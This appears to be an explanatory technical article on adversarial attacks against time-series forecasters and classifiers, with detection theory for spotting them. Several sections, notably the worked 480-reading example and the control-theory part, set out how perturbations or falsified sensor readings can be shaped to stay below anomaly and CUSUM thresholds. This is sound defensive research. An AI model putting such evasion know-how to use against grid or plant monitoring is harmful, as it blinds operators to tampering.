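# Local and global adversarial perturbations in time series, and why local anomaly detectors miss them

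## Local and global perturbations, and how detectors look at a series

A time series is a sequence of numerical readings in time order, such as the hourly demand on a power grid or the voltage of a heartbeat. Most models that take a whole series as input are either classifiers, which assign the series to a category such as normal or abnormal heartbeat, or forecasters, which predict the next readings. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make the model err. It can cause serious errors in both kinds of model, even if the altered series still looks ordinary.

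*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack on forecasts of hourly electricity consumption at the Northern Illinois hub of PJM, a large American grid operator. The forecaster is TimeGPT, a commercial time-series foundation model, which means a large pretrained forecaster that people apply to new series with little or no retraining. It reads 480 hourly values, or twenty days of history, and predicts the next 48. The paper alters these 480 inputs with a black-box attack, which works only by querying the model. The attack raised TimeGPT's mean absolute error by 59% and lowered its R², which is 100% for a perfect forecast, from 78.4% to 61.4%. Google's TimesFM is another time-series foundation model. It forecasts each channel of a plant separately and needs no data from that plant beforehand, as *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation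 Models* (2026) explains.

An attacker can distort a load forecast without touching the model, by tampering with the smart meters and outside feeds that supply the load data. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) describes how corrupted meter readings bias the forecast at a local control centre, which leads a virtual power plant (many small generators and batteries that trade as one) to make the wrong decisions on the electricity market.

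### The size of a perturbation

The clean series is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, with $T = 480$ in the load case. The attacker gives the model $x' = x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a list of $T$ numbers, one change for each hour. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the predicted class to a wrong one. A forecaster does not predict a class, so someone has to decide how far the forecast must move for an attack to succeed. Ma and colleagues do not count an attack that shifts the forecast only marginally.

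Researchers limit the size of $\delta$ in three main ways:

- the largest change at any step, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_t |\delta_t|$
- the total energy, $\|\delta\|_2^2 = \sum_t \delta_t^2$
- the number of steps changed, $\|\delta\|_0$, which counts the hours where $\delta_t \neq 0$

These measures can rank the same perturbations very differently. Moving all 480 readings by 0.1 gives a largest change of 0.1, an energy of 4.8 and a count of 480. Putting the same energy into one reading moves it by 2.19, about 22 times as much, and reduces the count to 1. The choice of limit therefore largely determines what kind of attack a study will find. A limit on the largest change doesn't restrict how many readings an attack alters, whereas a limit on the count doesn't restrict how much it alters each one.

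Some studies place more than one limit on the attacker. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) caps the change at every coordinate, expressly to avoid outlier detection, and restricts how many series the attacker may alter. It calls this "sparse", meaning sparse across series, not across hours. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) combines a bound ε on the change with an attack ratio r, and tests both at values from 0.25 to 1.

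### Why the standard attacks change every reading

FGSM, BIM and PGD come from image recognition. In their usual form, they are white-box attacks that use the model's internals to compute a gradient. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each reading would increase the model's error.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), takes one step, moving every reading up or down by the same amount ε, whichever increases the error. The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), takes many smaller steps of this kind and after each one clips the readings to within ε of their original values. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) adopts projected gradient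 descent (PGD) as its standard attack. PGD also repeats the step and returns the result to the permitted set each time, but the paper starts it from random points inside that set. BIM and PGD are similar enough that the software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements BIM as PGD with a limit on the largest change and no random start.

Attacks that use the sign of the gradient change every reading whose gradient is not exactly zero, because the sign is then either +1 or −1. An hour that barely affects the forecast therefore changes by as much as an hour that affects it a great deal. When the limit is on the largest change to any single reading, changing the less important hours does not reduce how much the attack can change the others.

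Goodfellow and colleagues also explain why many small changes can be effective, using a model that computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x$. A perturbation moves the sum by $w \cdot \delta$. If $\delta_t = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_t)$, every change pushes the sum in the same direction, and it moves by $\varepsilon m T$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight. The effect therefore grows in proportion to the length of the series, $T$, even though no reading moves by more than $\varepsilon$. Random noise of the same size usually has a much smaller effect on a long series because its changes mostly cancel. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but these attacks also work on them, which Goodfellow and colleagues take as evidence that the networks behave fairly linearly.

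A few years later, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) applied FGSM and BIM to time series. With ε = 0.1, the attacks cut a deep classifier's accuracy by an average of 43.2% and 56.89%, respectively, across 85 public datasets. Short series, including power-demand records with 24 readings each, were harder to attack, as one would expect from the weighted-sum argument. The attacks also work on TimesFM, a current forecaster very different from that classifier. When Ma and colleagues tested it on the Illinois load data, with 256 readings as input, R² fell from 77.4% to 43.5% under FGSM, 21.8% under BIM and 16.1% under PGD.

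### What "local" and "global" mean for a perturbation

A local perturbation changes only a few time steps or one short interval, while a global perturbation changes all or most time steps. Many papers use the terms "sparse" and "dense" instead.

The distinction between local and global perturbations is older than the work on time series. Kurakin and colleagues compared their attack, which could change every pixel of a photograph slightly, with another group's, which could change only the pixels on a pair of spectacle frames, but by a lot. For forecasting, *Learn from Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the FGSM and BIM attacks as global and nVITA, which alters a few readings in each input window, as local.

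Many attacks fall between local and global. The "sparse" attack in the experiments of Ma and colleagues alters 40% of the readings, or roughly 100 out of 256. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) concentrates its attack on the short stretch of a series that best separates one class from another, and adds a perturbation of a tenth of the magnitude everywhere else. Based on the paper's formula, about 99% of the perturbation's energy lies in the short stretch before a later filtering step, even though the attack changes readings across the whole series.

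"Global" also has meanings in this literature that have nothing to do with how many readings change. One is the universal perturbation, a single $\delta$ that works on many different inputs; *One Noise to Rule Them All* (2024) pursues the idea for several views of an image. A universal perturbation could perfectly well touch only three hours of a load series. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, mean something else again. For them "local" refers to the size of the change to one sample, and an attack is globally imperceptible if the altered series sits comfortably among the other members of its true class. They measure this with a ratio, the Camouflage Coefficient:

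$$C(x') = \frac{\|x' - m_i\| / d_i}{\|x' - m_j\| / d_j}$$

Here $m_i$ is the average series of the true class $i$, $m_j$ is the average series of the wrongly predicted class $j$, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the average distances of each class's members from its own centre. A small value means that the altered series still looks like a member of its own class. If the value is above 1, the series is relatively closer to the wrong class, so the model's mistake is not very surprising.

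*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* uses "global" and "local" to describe the output, according to whether the attacker aims to shift the whole forecast or only a segment of it. In what follows, both words refer to the input.

### What they mean for a detector

A local detector scores single points or short windows and raises an alarm if any score is too high. The simplest version, a point threshold, flags any hourly load outside a plausible range, or any hour whose residual (the difference between the reading and what a model predicted for it) is too large. The cap on each coordinate in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* is a precaution against this kind of check. A more elaborate version scores windows of, say, 24 hours. A neural network learns from clean data to compress a window and rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar shapes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so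 the reconstruction error serves as the window's score.

A whole-series detector computes a score that depends on all 480 readings. It might measure how strongly each reading correlates with the next across the full twenty days and compare the result with values from clean series. *INTARG* (2026) cites an example by Abdu-Aguye and colleagues, who summarise each series with a few lightweight descriptors and look for outliers among the summaries. ILID, by Ma and colleagues, is also a whole-series detector, since it compares forecasts made from different parts of the same input.

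Whether a detector is local depends on how it combines its scores. A detector that computes 480 hourly residuals but reacts only to the largest is still local, however long the series is. Adding the residuals instead would make it non-local, because a slight excess at every hour can raise the total even when no single hour is unusual.

Two kinds of perturbation and two kinds of detector give four cases. The entries below are what one would naively expect, before any evidence.

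| | Local detector | Whole-series detector |
|---|---|---|
| **Local perturbation** | Likely to notice, if the altered readings move far enough | May miss it, since a few altered hours have little weight among 480 |
| **Global perturbation** | May miss it, since no hour or window looks unusual | Likely to notice, if its statistic responds to this kind of change |

### Thresholds and the two error rates

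A detector raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. Defenders usually set this threshold using only clean data. They run the detector on a collection of clean series, sort the scores, and choose a threshold that only a tolerable share of them would cross. That share is the false rejection rate (FRR), the proportion of clean inputs that the detector wrongly flags as adversarial. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the proportion of adversarial inputs that it wrongly accepts as clean. Defenders can choose the FRR in advance, at least approximately, but not the FAR, because it depends on what the attacker does.

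The actual FRR matches the preset one only approximately. With TimeGPT, Ma and colleagues had 268 clean load series and used half of them to set the threshold. Allowing one false alarm among those 134 gives a preset FRR of 0.7%. On the other half, the actual rate ranged from 0.7% to 5.2%, depending on the detector's settings. This is not very surprising, because the one or two most extreme series in a small sample determine the threshold.

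Lowering one rate also raises the other, so a reported FAR means little without the corresponding FRR. On a different dataset, of transformer temperatures, the same group raised the preset FRR from 1% to 3%. The share of clean inputs wrongly flagged rose from 1.9% to 5.8%, and the share of adversarial inputs let through fell from 8.7% to 2.9%.

Local detectors run many tests on each series, and any of them can raise a false alarm, so each test needs a high threshold. Suppose a detector checks each of the 480 hours separately, and the clean residuals are independent and normally distributed. To keep the FRR for the whole series at 1%, each check can misfire only about once in 48,000 readings, which puts the threshold more than four standard deviations from the mean. Real residuals are not independent, since a heatwave pushes up many hours together, so this figure is only a rough guide. An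 attacker who moves each reading by a tenth of a standard deviation shifts it by only a small fraction of the distance from the mean to the threshold.

### The disagreement

Ma and colleagues argue that attackers optimise the perturbation over the entire input and exploit dependencies that run across it, and that this "renders local detection methods ineffective". The claim is plausible, but they did not include a local detector in their experiments, so they did not measure how badly one would perform.

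Other researchers take nearly the opposite view. Both Xiao and colleagues and Gu and colleagues hold that global perturbations are more conspicuous than local ones in time series, and *Evaluating Model Robustness Using Adaptive Sparse L0 Regularization* (2024) likewise calls sparse changes the stealthier threat. However, Gu and colleagues also remark that a single altered point can be remarkably noticeable in a time series, much as an altered row of pixels would be in an image.

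Part of the disagreement arises because Gu and colleagues have in mind a person inspecting a plot, while Ma and colleagues are concerned with an automatic detector, and the two can miss different things. But the dispute remains, because the sawtooth that Xiao and colleagues point to in an FGSM attack shows up within a handful of neighbouring readings. A local detector that scores short windows could in principle pick it up, even though the perturbation covers the entire series.

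## Detection theory: small changes at every step against large changes at a few

A perturbation that covers the whole series can be hidden or conspicuous, depending on what the model and the detector each add up. If the model only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, one can calculate both sums exactly.

### How small changes accumulate

An attack that matches the sign of every weight moves the weighted sum by $\varepsilon \sum_t |w_t|$, which is the $\varepsilon m T$ derived above. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography" because the model responds to a faint pattern that happens to line up with its weights, but not to much larger patterns that don't.

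One of their control experiments shows that the alignment of the changes matters more than the size. A network trained on ordinary images of handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training it on images with a random change of $\pm\varepsilon$ at every pixel only reduced the error rate to 86.2%, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%.

To judge whether a shift of $\varepsilon \sum_t |w_t|$ is large, one has to compare it with how much the output varies anyway. Suppose each reading contains independent noise with a variance of 1. The noise then gives the output a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sum_t w_t^2}$, and the attack moves it by

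$$\frac{\varepsilon \sum_t |w_t|}{\sqrt{\sum_t w_t^2}}$$

standard deviations. With equal weights this is $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$. If a single weight dominates, it is only about $\varepsilon$, so small changes accumulate only in a model that draws on many readings. A forecaster that relies almost entirely on the last three hours gives an attacker little reason to touch the other 477.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) also arrives at the square root, as a correction to Goodfellow and colleagues, who assumed that the typical weight stays the same size as inputs are added. In practice, engineers give a neuron with more inputs smaller starting weights, so that its output keeps the same variance. The typical weight therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the total shift grows like $\sqrt{T}$ instead of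 $T$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for many standard architectures before training. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training, but strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps the network's gradients small) weakened and eventually removed it.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the clean output $w \cdot x$ also grows with the number of inputs, so the ratio of the shift to the output stays constant. They enlarged images of digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, and the changes that fooled a linear classifier were just as visible as before, so the extra inputs didn't help the attacker. The objection seems right when the extra inputs mostly repeat the old ones, as interpolated pixels do and as recording the same twenty days of load every minute would. It is weaker for detection, where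 the shift should be compared with the noise.

Tanay and Griffin also construct a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The right half of each image is black in one class and white in the other, so an image that crosses the boundary has visibly changed class. Accumulation therefore explains how far the output moves, but not whether that is far enough to change the decision.

### Where deep networks depart from the weighted sum

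This arithmetic holds for a deep network only if its gradient stays roughly constant over the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues expected that it would, because designers make networks, including LSTMs, which read sequences, nearly linear so that they are easier to train. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that higher-order terms could dominate for a perturbation of finite size, although the linear term dominated in their experiments.

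There is also evidence against near-linearity. Many networks are piecewise linear, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to compute exactly where each linear piece ends along a line between two inputs. They found that clean images and their FGSM versions lie in different pieces, and that a line in the FGSM direction crosses more pieces than lines in random directions. They conclude that a core assumption of the linear explanation is false for the networks they examined. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) reports that some adversarial examples violate local linearity, and that less linear classifiers are no more robust.

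Gradient attacks can still succeed. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient step finds adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights, including networks with several layers. The weighted sum is more useful for explaining why many small changes can add up than for predicting the damage to a particular forecaster.

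### Four ways to test the residuals

Let $r_1, \dots, r_T$ be the residuals, scaled so that on clean data they are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Assume the attack adds $\delta_t$ to $r_t$. This assumption favors the detector, because a forecaster whose inputs already include altered values may partly adapt to them, so that less than the full $\delta_t$ reaches the residual.

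A point detector uses the maximum, $M = \max_t |r_t|$. The largest of $n$ clean values usually lies near $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ (with the natural logarithm), and *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) uses this as the approximate threshold for long series. It rises very slowly, from 3.5 for 480 readings to 5.3 for a million. At $T = 480$ the approximation is a little low, and holding false alarms to 1% takes a threshold of 4.25. A detector that scores windows works the same way, with one score per window.

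The energy test uses $E = \sum_t r_t^2$. On clean data, $E$ has mean $T$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2T}$. A perturbation raises the mean by its energy, $\sum_t \delta_t^2$, and how that energy is distributed over the series makes no difference.

Higher criticism counts how many readings are moderately unusual. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a young psychologist, proud that 11 of his 250 tests were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would give 12.5. Donoho and Jin turned the idea into a test that makes this comparison at every level $a$ up to some limit $a_0$ and keeps the largest excess:

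$$HC = \max_{0 < a \le a_0} \frac{\sqrt{T}\,\left(F(a) - a\right)}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}$$

Here $F(a)$ is the share of readings significant at level $a$. The denominator scales the excess to a standard deviation of about 1 at any one level on clean data.

The last test, a matched test, requires knowledge of the direction in which the attacker pushes. For a sign attack on the weighted sum it is

$$S = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} \sum_t \mathrm{sign}(w_t)\, r_t$$

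On clean data, $S$ is a standard normal variable, and the attack shifts its mean by $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$. Radar receivers use the same principle when they correlate the incoming signal with a copy of the pulse they sent. If all the weights have the same sign, $S$ is a scaled sum of the residuals, similar to the running total kept by CUSUM, a detector common in control engineering.

### A worked example with 480 readings

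Suppose $T = 480$, the weights are $+1$ or $-1$ in no particular pattern, and an attacker moves every reading by $\varepsilon = 0.2$ in the harmful direction. The output shifts by $0.2 \times 480 = 96$. Noise gives the output a standard deviation of $\sqrt{480} \approx 21.9$, so the attack shifts it by about 4.4 standard deviations. Random changes of the same size would typically shift it by only 0.2 standard deviations.

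An attacker could get the same shift of 96 by moving 12 readings by 8 each. The table compares these two attacks with a single reading that is off by 6. Each test has a 1% false-alarm rate for the whole series, and the percentages are the chance that it raises an alarm.

| | 0.2 at all 480 readings | 8 at 12 readings | 6 at one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the model's output | 96 | 96 | 6 |
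| Energy of the perturbation | 19.2 | 768 | 36 |
| Largest single residual | 1.4% | about 100% | 96% |
| Largest energy in any 24-hour window | 1.8% | about 100% | 67% |
| Energy of the whole series | 4.5% | about 100% | 12% |
| Matched test | 98% | 98% | 2% |

The point detector's 1.4% detection rate on the global attack is barely above the 1% expected from false alarms alone, and scoring whole days instead of single hours hardly helps. So the intuition behind Ma and colleagues' claim, that local detection fails against changes spread over the whole input, holds in this setting.

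The energy test also fails, even though it uses all 480 readings. The perturbation raises $E$ by 19.2, but $E$ varies by about 31 from one clean series to the next. Higher criticism does no better. At the 5% level, the expected number of significant readings is 24 in a clean series and about 26 in the attacked one. This excess is less than half a standard deviation, and no other level gives a much larger one.

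The 12-reading attack is far easier to catch because it uses more energy, as the energy row shows. For a model with equal weights, spreading the change evenly across all the readings produces a given shift in the output with the least energy. Producing the same shift by changing only one fortieth of the readings takes forty times as much. Comparisons that fix the energy or the largest change instead can give a different impression of which attack is stealthier, because the attacks then do different amounts of damage.

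### Why a test that doesn't know the direction can't do much better

Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010) note in *Global testing under sparse alternatives* that the energy test maximises the minimum power against all perturbations above a given energy. So at a 1% false-alarm rate, no other test can guarantee more than its 4.5% detection rate against every perturbation with an energy of 19.2. A higher guarantee requires some knowledge of what the perturbation looks like.

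They also give the limit for long series. Suppose the attacker changes $S$ readings by $+A$ or $-A$, with signs the detector can't predict. When $S$ is at least of the order of $\sqrt{T}$, which is the dense regime, every test becomes powerless as the series gets longer if

$$\frac{A^2 S}{\sqrt{T}} \to 0$$

"Powerless" means that the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to 1, as they would if the defender ignored the data and guessed. If the same quantity instead tends to infinity, the energy test detects the attack reliably.

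For an attack on every reading, $S = T$ and $A = \varepsilon$, so the border is around $\varepsilon \approx T^{-1/4}$. For the matched test, it is around $T^{-1/2}$. At $T = 480$ these borders are 0.21 and 0.046, so the example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ is close to the upper one. They are orders of magnitude, not sharp cut-offs, but the ratio between them grows with the length of the series. With a million readings, they are 0.032 and 0.001. A change of 0.01 at every reading then moves the model's output by ten standard deviations and the energy statistic by 0.07 standard deviations.

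The same fourth root appears in covert radio communication. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) considers a sender who hides a faint message from a warden. The warden knows the protocol, the timing and the noise variance $\sigma^2$, but not any secret key. Over $n$ steps, the sender can use power of about $2\sigma^2\sqrt{\kappa/n}$ per step, where $\kappa$ limits how far the statistics of the warden's received signal may differ from those of noise alone. The permitted amplitude is therefore proportional to $n^{-1/4}$. Concentrating the power in a few bursts wouldn't let the sender hide more, to first order.

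Their $\sigma^2$ is the variance left after the warden subtracts every public signal as well as possible, so it includes the warden's estimation error. Similarly, in a load series, a worse forecaster should leave the detector with larger clean residuals and let an attacker make larger changes without being detected. The parallel is incomplete because the sender wants to transmit as many bits as possible, while the attacker only wants to change one sum.

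### How much the detector needs to know

The detector therefore has to use both the whole series and information about the direction in which the model is sensitive. Even a detector that is given every sign catches the attack only about 19% of the time if it adds up the residuals separately for each day and raises an alarm when any of the 20 daily sums is too large.

A matched test can still detect the attack when some of its signs are wrong, but its detection rate falls sharply as more of them are. In the 480-reading example, the test detects the attack 88% of the time with 90% of the signs right, 45% with 75% right, and only 7% with 60% right.

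A list of candidate directions can also be enough. Suppose the forecaster predicts 48 hours and the attacker may push any one of those predictions up or down. The defender can run 96 matched tests, one for each hour and direction, with the threshold raised to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, and still detect the attack about 75% of the time. With 1,000 directions, the detection rate is still about 55%. The energy test fails because it has to allow for all $2^{480}$ possible patterns of signs.

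A defender who owns the model can get candidate directions from its gradient. If the model is a weighted sum, this amounts to checking its output. When the weights are all $\pm 1$, $S$ is the output minus its expected value, divided by its standard deviation. The matched test measures the quantity the attacker has to move, so it catches both versions of the attack equally often.

Detection is harder in practice. A load forecaster's output also changes when actual demand changes, so the defender needs an independent estimate of the clean forecast. Some checks try to get one by comparing several of the model's own forecasts. A deep network's gradient also depends on the input, and the defender can compute it only from the altered input. If that input lies in a different linear piece of the network from the clean one, as Sotoudeh and Thakur found for images, some of the gradient's signs will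 be wrong.

### Few altered readings, and how a long series dilutes them

The last column of the table shows the opposite failure, where a single reading is off by 6 standard deviations. A point detector catches this change 96% of the time. The energy test catches it 12% of the time because the change's contribution of 36 is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation of the other 479 readings. Averaging the residuals would be even worse, since the change moves the average by only 0.0125 standard deviations.

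Longer series make this dilution more severe. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that the size a single change must have to be detected grows like $T^{1/4}$ for the energy test and like $\sqrt{2\log T}$ for the maximum. With a million readings, these are roughly 32 and 5. Donoho and Jin prove a related result for Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of all the p-values (the probability, for each reading, of a value at least that extreme on clean data). If the number of altered readings is much smaller than $\sqrt{T}$ and none of them stands out from the largest clean values, the sum can't separate attacked series from clean ones, however long they are.

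The matched test in the table detects the change to a single reading only 2% of the time. This does no harm in the example, because changing one reading by 6 moves the output by only 6. It becomes a weakness if the model depends more heavily on that reading than the detector was designed for, as could plausibly happen with a heartbeat classifier that relies mainly on one peak.

Between one altered reading and all of them lies a range that statisticians have mapped in detail. Write the number of altered readings as $T^{1-\alpha}$, so that a larger $\alpha$ means a sparser attack, and the size of each change as $\sqrt{2 r \log T}$. The statistician Yuri Ingster showed that for $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 1 there is a sharp boundary:

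$$\rho^*(\alpha) = \begin{cases} \alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}, & \tfrac{1}{2} < \alpha < \tfrac{3}{4} \\ \left(1 - \sqrt{1-\alpha}\right)^2, & \tfrac{3}{4} \le \alpha < 1 \end{cases}$$

No test works on a very long series if $r$ is below $\rho^*(\alpha)$. The main result of Donoho and Jin is that higher criticism works whenever $r$ is above this boundary, even if the number and size of the attacker's changes are unknown. The maximum test has the boundary $(1-\sqrt{1-\alpha})^2$ for all $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 1, so it matches the best possible test in the sparsest cases ($\alpha \ge 3/4$) but is worse between 1/2 and 3/4. For 480 readings, $\alpha = 1/2$ corresponds to about 22 altered readings and $\alpha = 3/4$ to about 5, but these boundaries are asymptotic and should not be treated as exact for a series this short.

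The evidence is easiest to overlook in the middle range, where too few readings are altered to affect the total and each altered reading is smaller than the largest clean values. The most extreme readings are therefore mostly clean, and the sign of an attack is a slight excess of moderately large residuals. Donoho and Jin's simulation uses a million readings, of which 1,000 have a mean of about 2. In a clean series of that length, the largest value would be around 5.

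The theory may apply only to very long series. In one case that higher criticism should eventually detect ($\alpha = 1/2$ and $r = 0.05$), the expected signal at ten billion readings is 2.29, still below the 2.50 that approximates the size of the statistic on clean data. With $r = 0.1$, the signal already exceeds 2.50 at a million readings. Higher criticism is therefore an interesting option for series of a few hundred readings, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will beat a simpler test.

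A defender can guard against both dense and sparse attacks by running two tests and splitting the false-alarm budget between them. Arias-Castro and colleagues suggest combining the energy test and higher criticism this way. The combined test handles attacks that alter any number of readings, but it uses no information about the attack's direction, so the global attack in the example would evade it nearly every time.

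### Correlated residuals

All the figures so far are for independent noise, but real residuals are usually correlated. If each residual has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it, a defender who keeps the old threshold for the energy test will see false alarms on about 13% of clean series instead of 1%.

A defender who knows the correlation can turn it to advantage by replacing each residual with

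$$u_t = \frac{r_t - 0.8\, r_{t-1}}{0.6}$$

which makes the noise independent again, with a variance of 1. Statisticians call this whitening. It does very different things to different perturbations. If the changes of 0.2 go up and down irregularly, whitening raises the energy of the perturbation from 19.2 to about 87, and the energy test now detects it about 63% of the time, without knowing the direction. If the changes all have the same sign, their energy falls to about 2 and the energy test is nearly blind. Even a matched test finds such a shift only about 19% of the time, because the clean residuals drift up and down in much the same way.

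Xiao and colleagues point to a sawtooth pattern in FGSM attacks. When the clean series is smooth, this jagged perturbation stands out in the differences between neighbouring readings. The evidence is local, but if each difference is small, no single pair of readings contains enough of it, so a detector has to add up the differences over the series. In the irregular case, a point detector applied to the whitened residuals raises an alarm only about 3.5% of the time.

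*Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (Hall and Jin, 2009) proves in general that, for sparse changes at random positions, independent noise is the hardest case if the defender knows the correlation and uses it. Ordinary higher criticism can't benefit from the correlation because its result doesn't depend on the order of the readings. The paper's modified version whitens the data first.

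Correlation doesn't always make detection easier, however. In *Minimax rates for sparse signal detection under correlation*, Kotekal and Gao (2021) study noise in which every pair of readings is equally correlated. They find that strong correlation makes detection easier, moderate correlation makes it harder, and weak correlation makes no difference. A heatwave that raises readings across many hours together is closer to this setting than to one where correlation fades from one hour to the next.

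### Uncertainty about what is normal

The calculations also assume that the defender knows exactly how clean residuals behave. For the energy test, small errors here are fatal. Engineers who look for weak radio signals have long known that if the noise power is uncertain, there is a signal strength below which an energy detector fails however many observations it has. They call it the SNR wall, after the signal-to-noise ratio. *BCI-Walls* (2022), which applies the idea to brain recordings, gives the formula

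$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{wall}} = \rho - \frac{1}{\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the factor by which the true noise power may differ from its assumed value in either direction. In the worked example the signal-to-noise ratio is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, which puts the wall at $\rho \approx 1.02$. If the defender is unsure of the clean variance by more than about 2%, no amount of extra data will let the energy test detect this attack reliably. Two per cent is very little. A variance estimated from a single clean series of 480 readings has a standard error of about 6.5%, and the variance of load residuals probably changes by more than that between seasons.

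More elaborate detectors can also have SNR walls. One such detector compares the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the data's covariance and doesn't need to know the noise power. In *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing*, Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016) prove that it still has a wall when the amount of correlation in the noise is uncertain, as it normally is in time series.

Standard higher criticism starts from p-values, so it requires knowing the entire clean distribution. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) develops alternatives for when that distribution is unknown. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) explains that these tests assume only that the clean distribution is symmetric. An attack that pushes half the readings up and half down could preserve that symmetry, so these tests may miss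 it.

A wrong variance affects the matched test less, since a 2% error in the variance moves its threshold by only 1%, but a biased forecaster affects it more. If the forecaster's ordinary errors are biased by 0.05 at each reading in the direction the model is sensitive to, they add up as an attack does and shift $S$ by 1.1 standard deviations on clean data. This raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 11%.

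## Control theory: attacks kept below a residual detector's threshold

The attacker in the 480-reading example adds a fixed pattern to the residuals without knowing the noise. Control engineers usually assume a more capable attacker, who sees each sensor reading before the plant's operator does, knows the detector and its threshold, and can replace the reading with any other value. This attacker can always avoid an alarm by keeping the readings close enough to what the operator expects, so the important question is how much harm the attacker can do without raising one.

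### How a plant model checks its sensors

An operator who knows how fast water flows into and out of a tank can predict its level a second from now. If the inlet is open, the outlet is shut and the sensor reports a falling level, something is wrong with a valve or the sensor. When no sensor measures the plant's full state, engineers often use a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next reading from its estimate of the state, then corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference between the predicted and received readings. False readings therefore pull both the estimate and later predictions away from the truth.

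With $m$ sensors, the residual $r_k$ at step $k$ is a list of $m$ numbers with covariance $\Sigma$ on clean data. Engineers combine them into one score,

$$z_k = r_k^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} r_k$$

which averages $m$ on clean data. For a single sensor scaled to a variance of 1, it is simply $r_k^2$.

The chi-squared test raises an alarm whenever $z_k$ exceeds a threshold $c$. Its windowed version adds up the last $\ell$ scores and raises an alarm if

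$$\sum_{i=k-\ell+1}^{k} z_i > c_\ell$$

As Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, explain, clean sums follow a chi-squared distribution with $m\ell$ degrees of freedom, so the operator can read the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate from a table. CUSUM has no fixed window. It keeps a running total,

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + |r_k| - b)$$

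and raises an alarm when $S_k$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, after which the total restarts at zero. The allowance $b$ absorbs ordinary noise. Some versions add $z_k$ instead of $|r_k|$.

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) calls a test stateless if it judges each step separately and stateful if it carries a statistic forward. Stateless tests are local detectors, and so are windowed tests with short windows. CUSUM can accumulate evidence over the whole series, but it discards that evidence each time its total falls back to zero.

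### A small bias that adds up, and one that doesn't

Suppose a single-step test raises an alarm when $|r_k|$ exceeds 4.25, and a CUSUM has $b = 1$ and $\tau = 10$. Each gives fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 readings on clean, independent normal residuals with a variance of 1. An attacker replaces every reading so that the residual is 1.5. The single-step test never raises an alarm. CUSUM gains 0.5 at each step, reaches 10 after 20 steps and raises an alarm at the 21st.

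If the attacker instead holds the residual at 1, each step adds 1 to the total and subtracts 1, so the total doesn't change however long the attack lasts. With a residual of 0.9, the total falls.

The operator can't eliminate this room for attack by lowering $b$, because clean residuals have an average size of about 0.8. With $b$ below that, the total would climb on clean data until it caused a false alarm. For the version that adds $z_k$, Murguia and Ruths (2017) prove in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* that the total stays bounded on clean data if $b$ is larger than $m$. In their simulation, setting $b$ only 5% below $m$ made the total keep growing.

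An attacker who can't cancel the noise must use a smaller attack to stay undetected. Adding a constant 1 to noisy readings raises the average $|r_k|$ to 1.17, and the CUSUM total slowly climbs. But the attack of 0.2 per reading from the worked example raises the average only from 0.80 to 0.81, so this CUSUM would miss it too. Taking the absolute value discards each residual's sign, as the energy test does. A detector that kept the signs would detect a residual held at +1 very quickly, because the residuals would no longer cancel.

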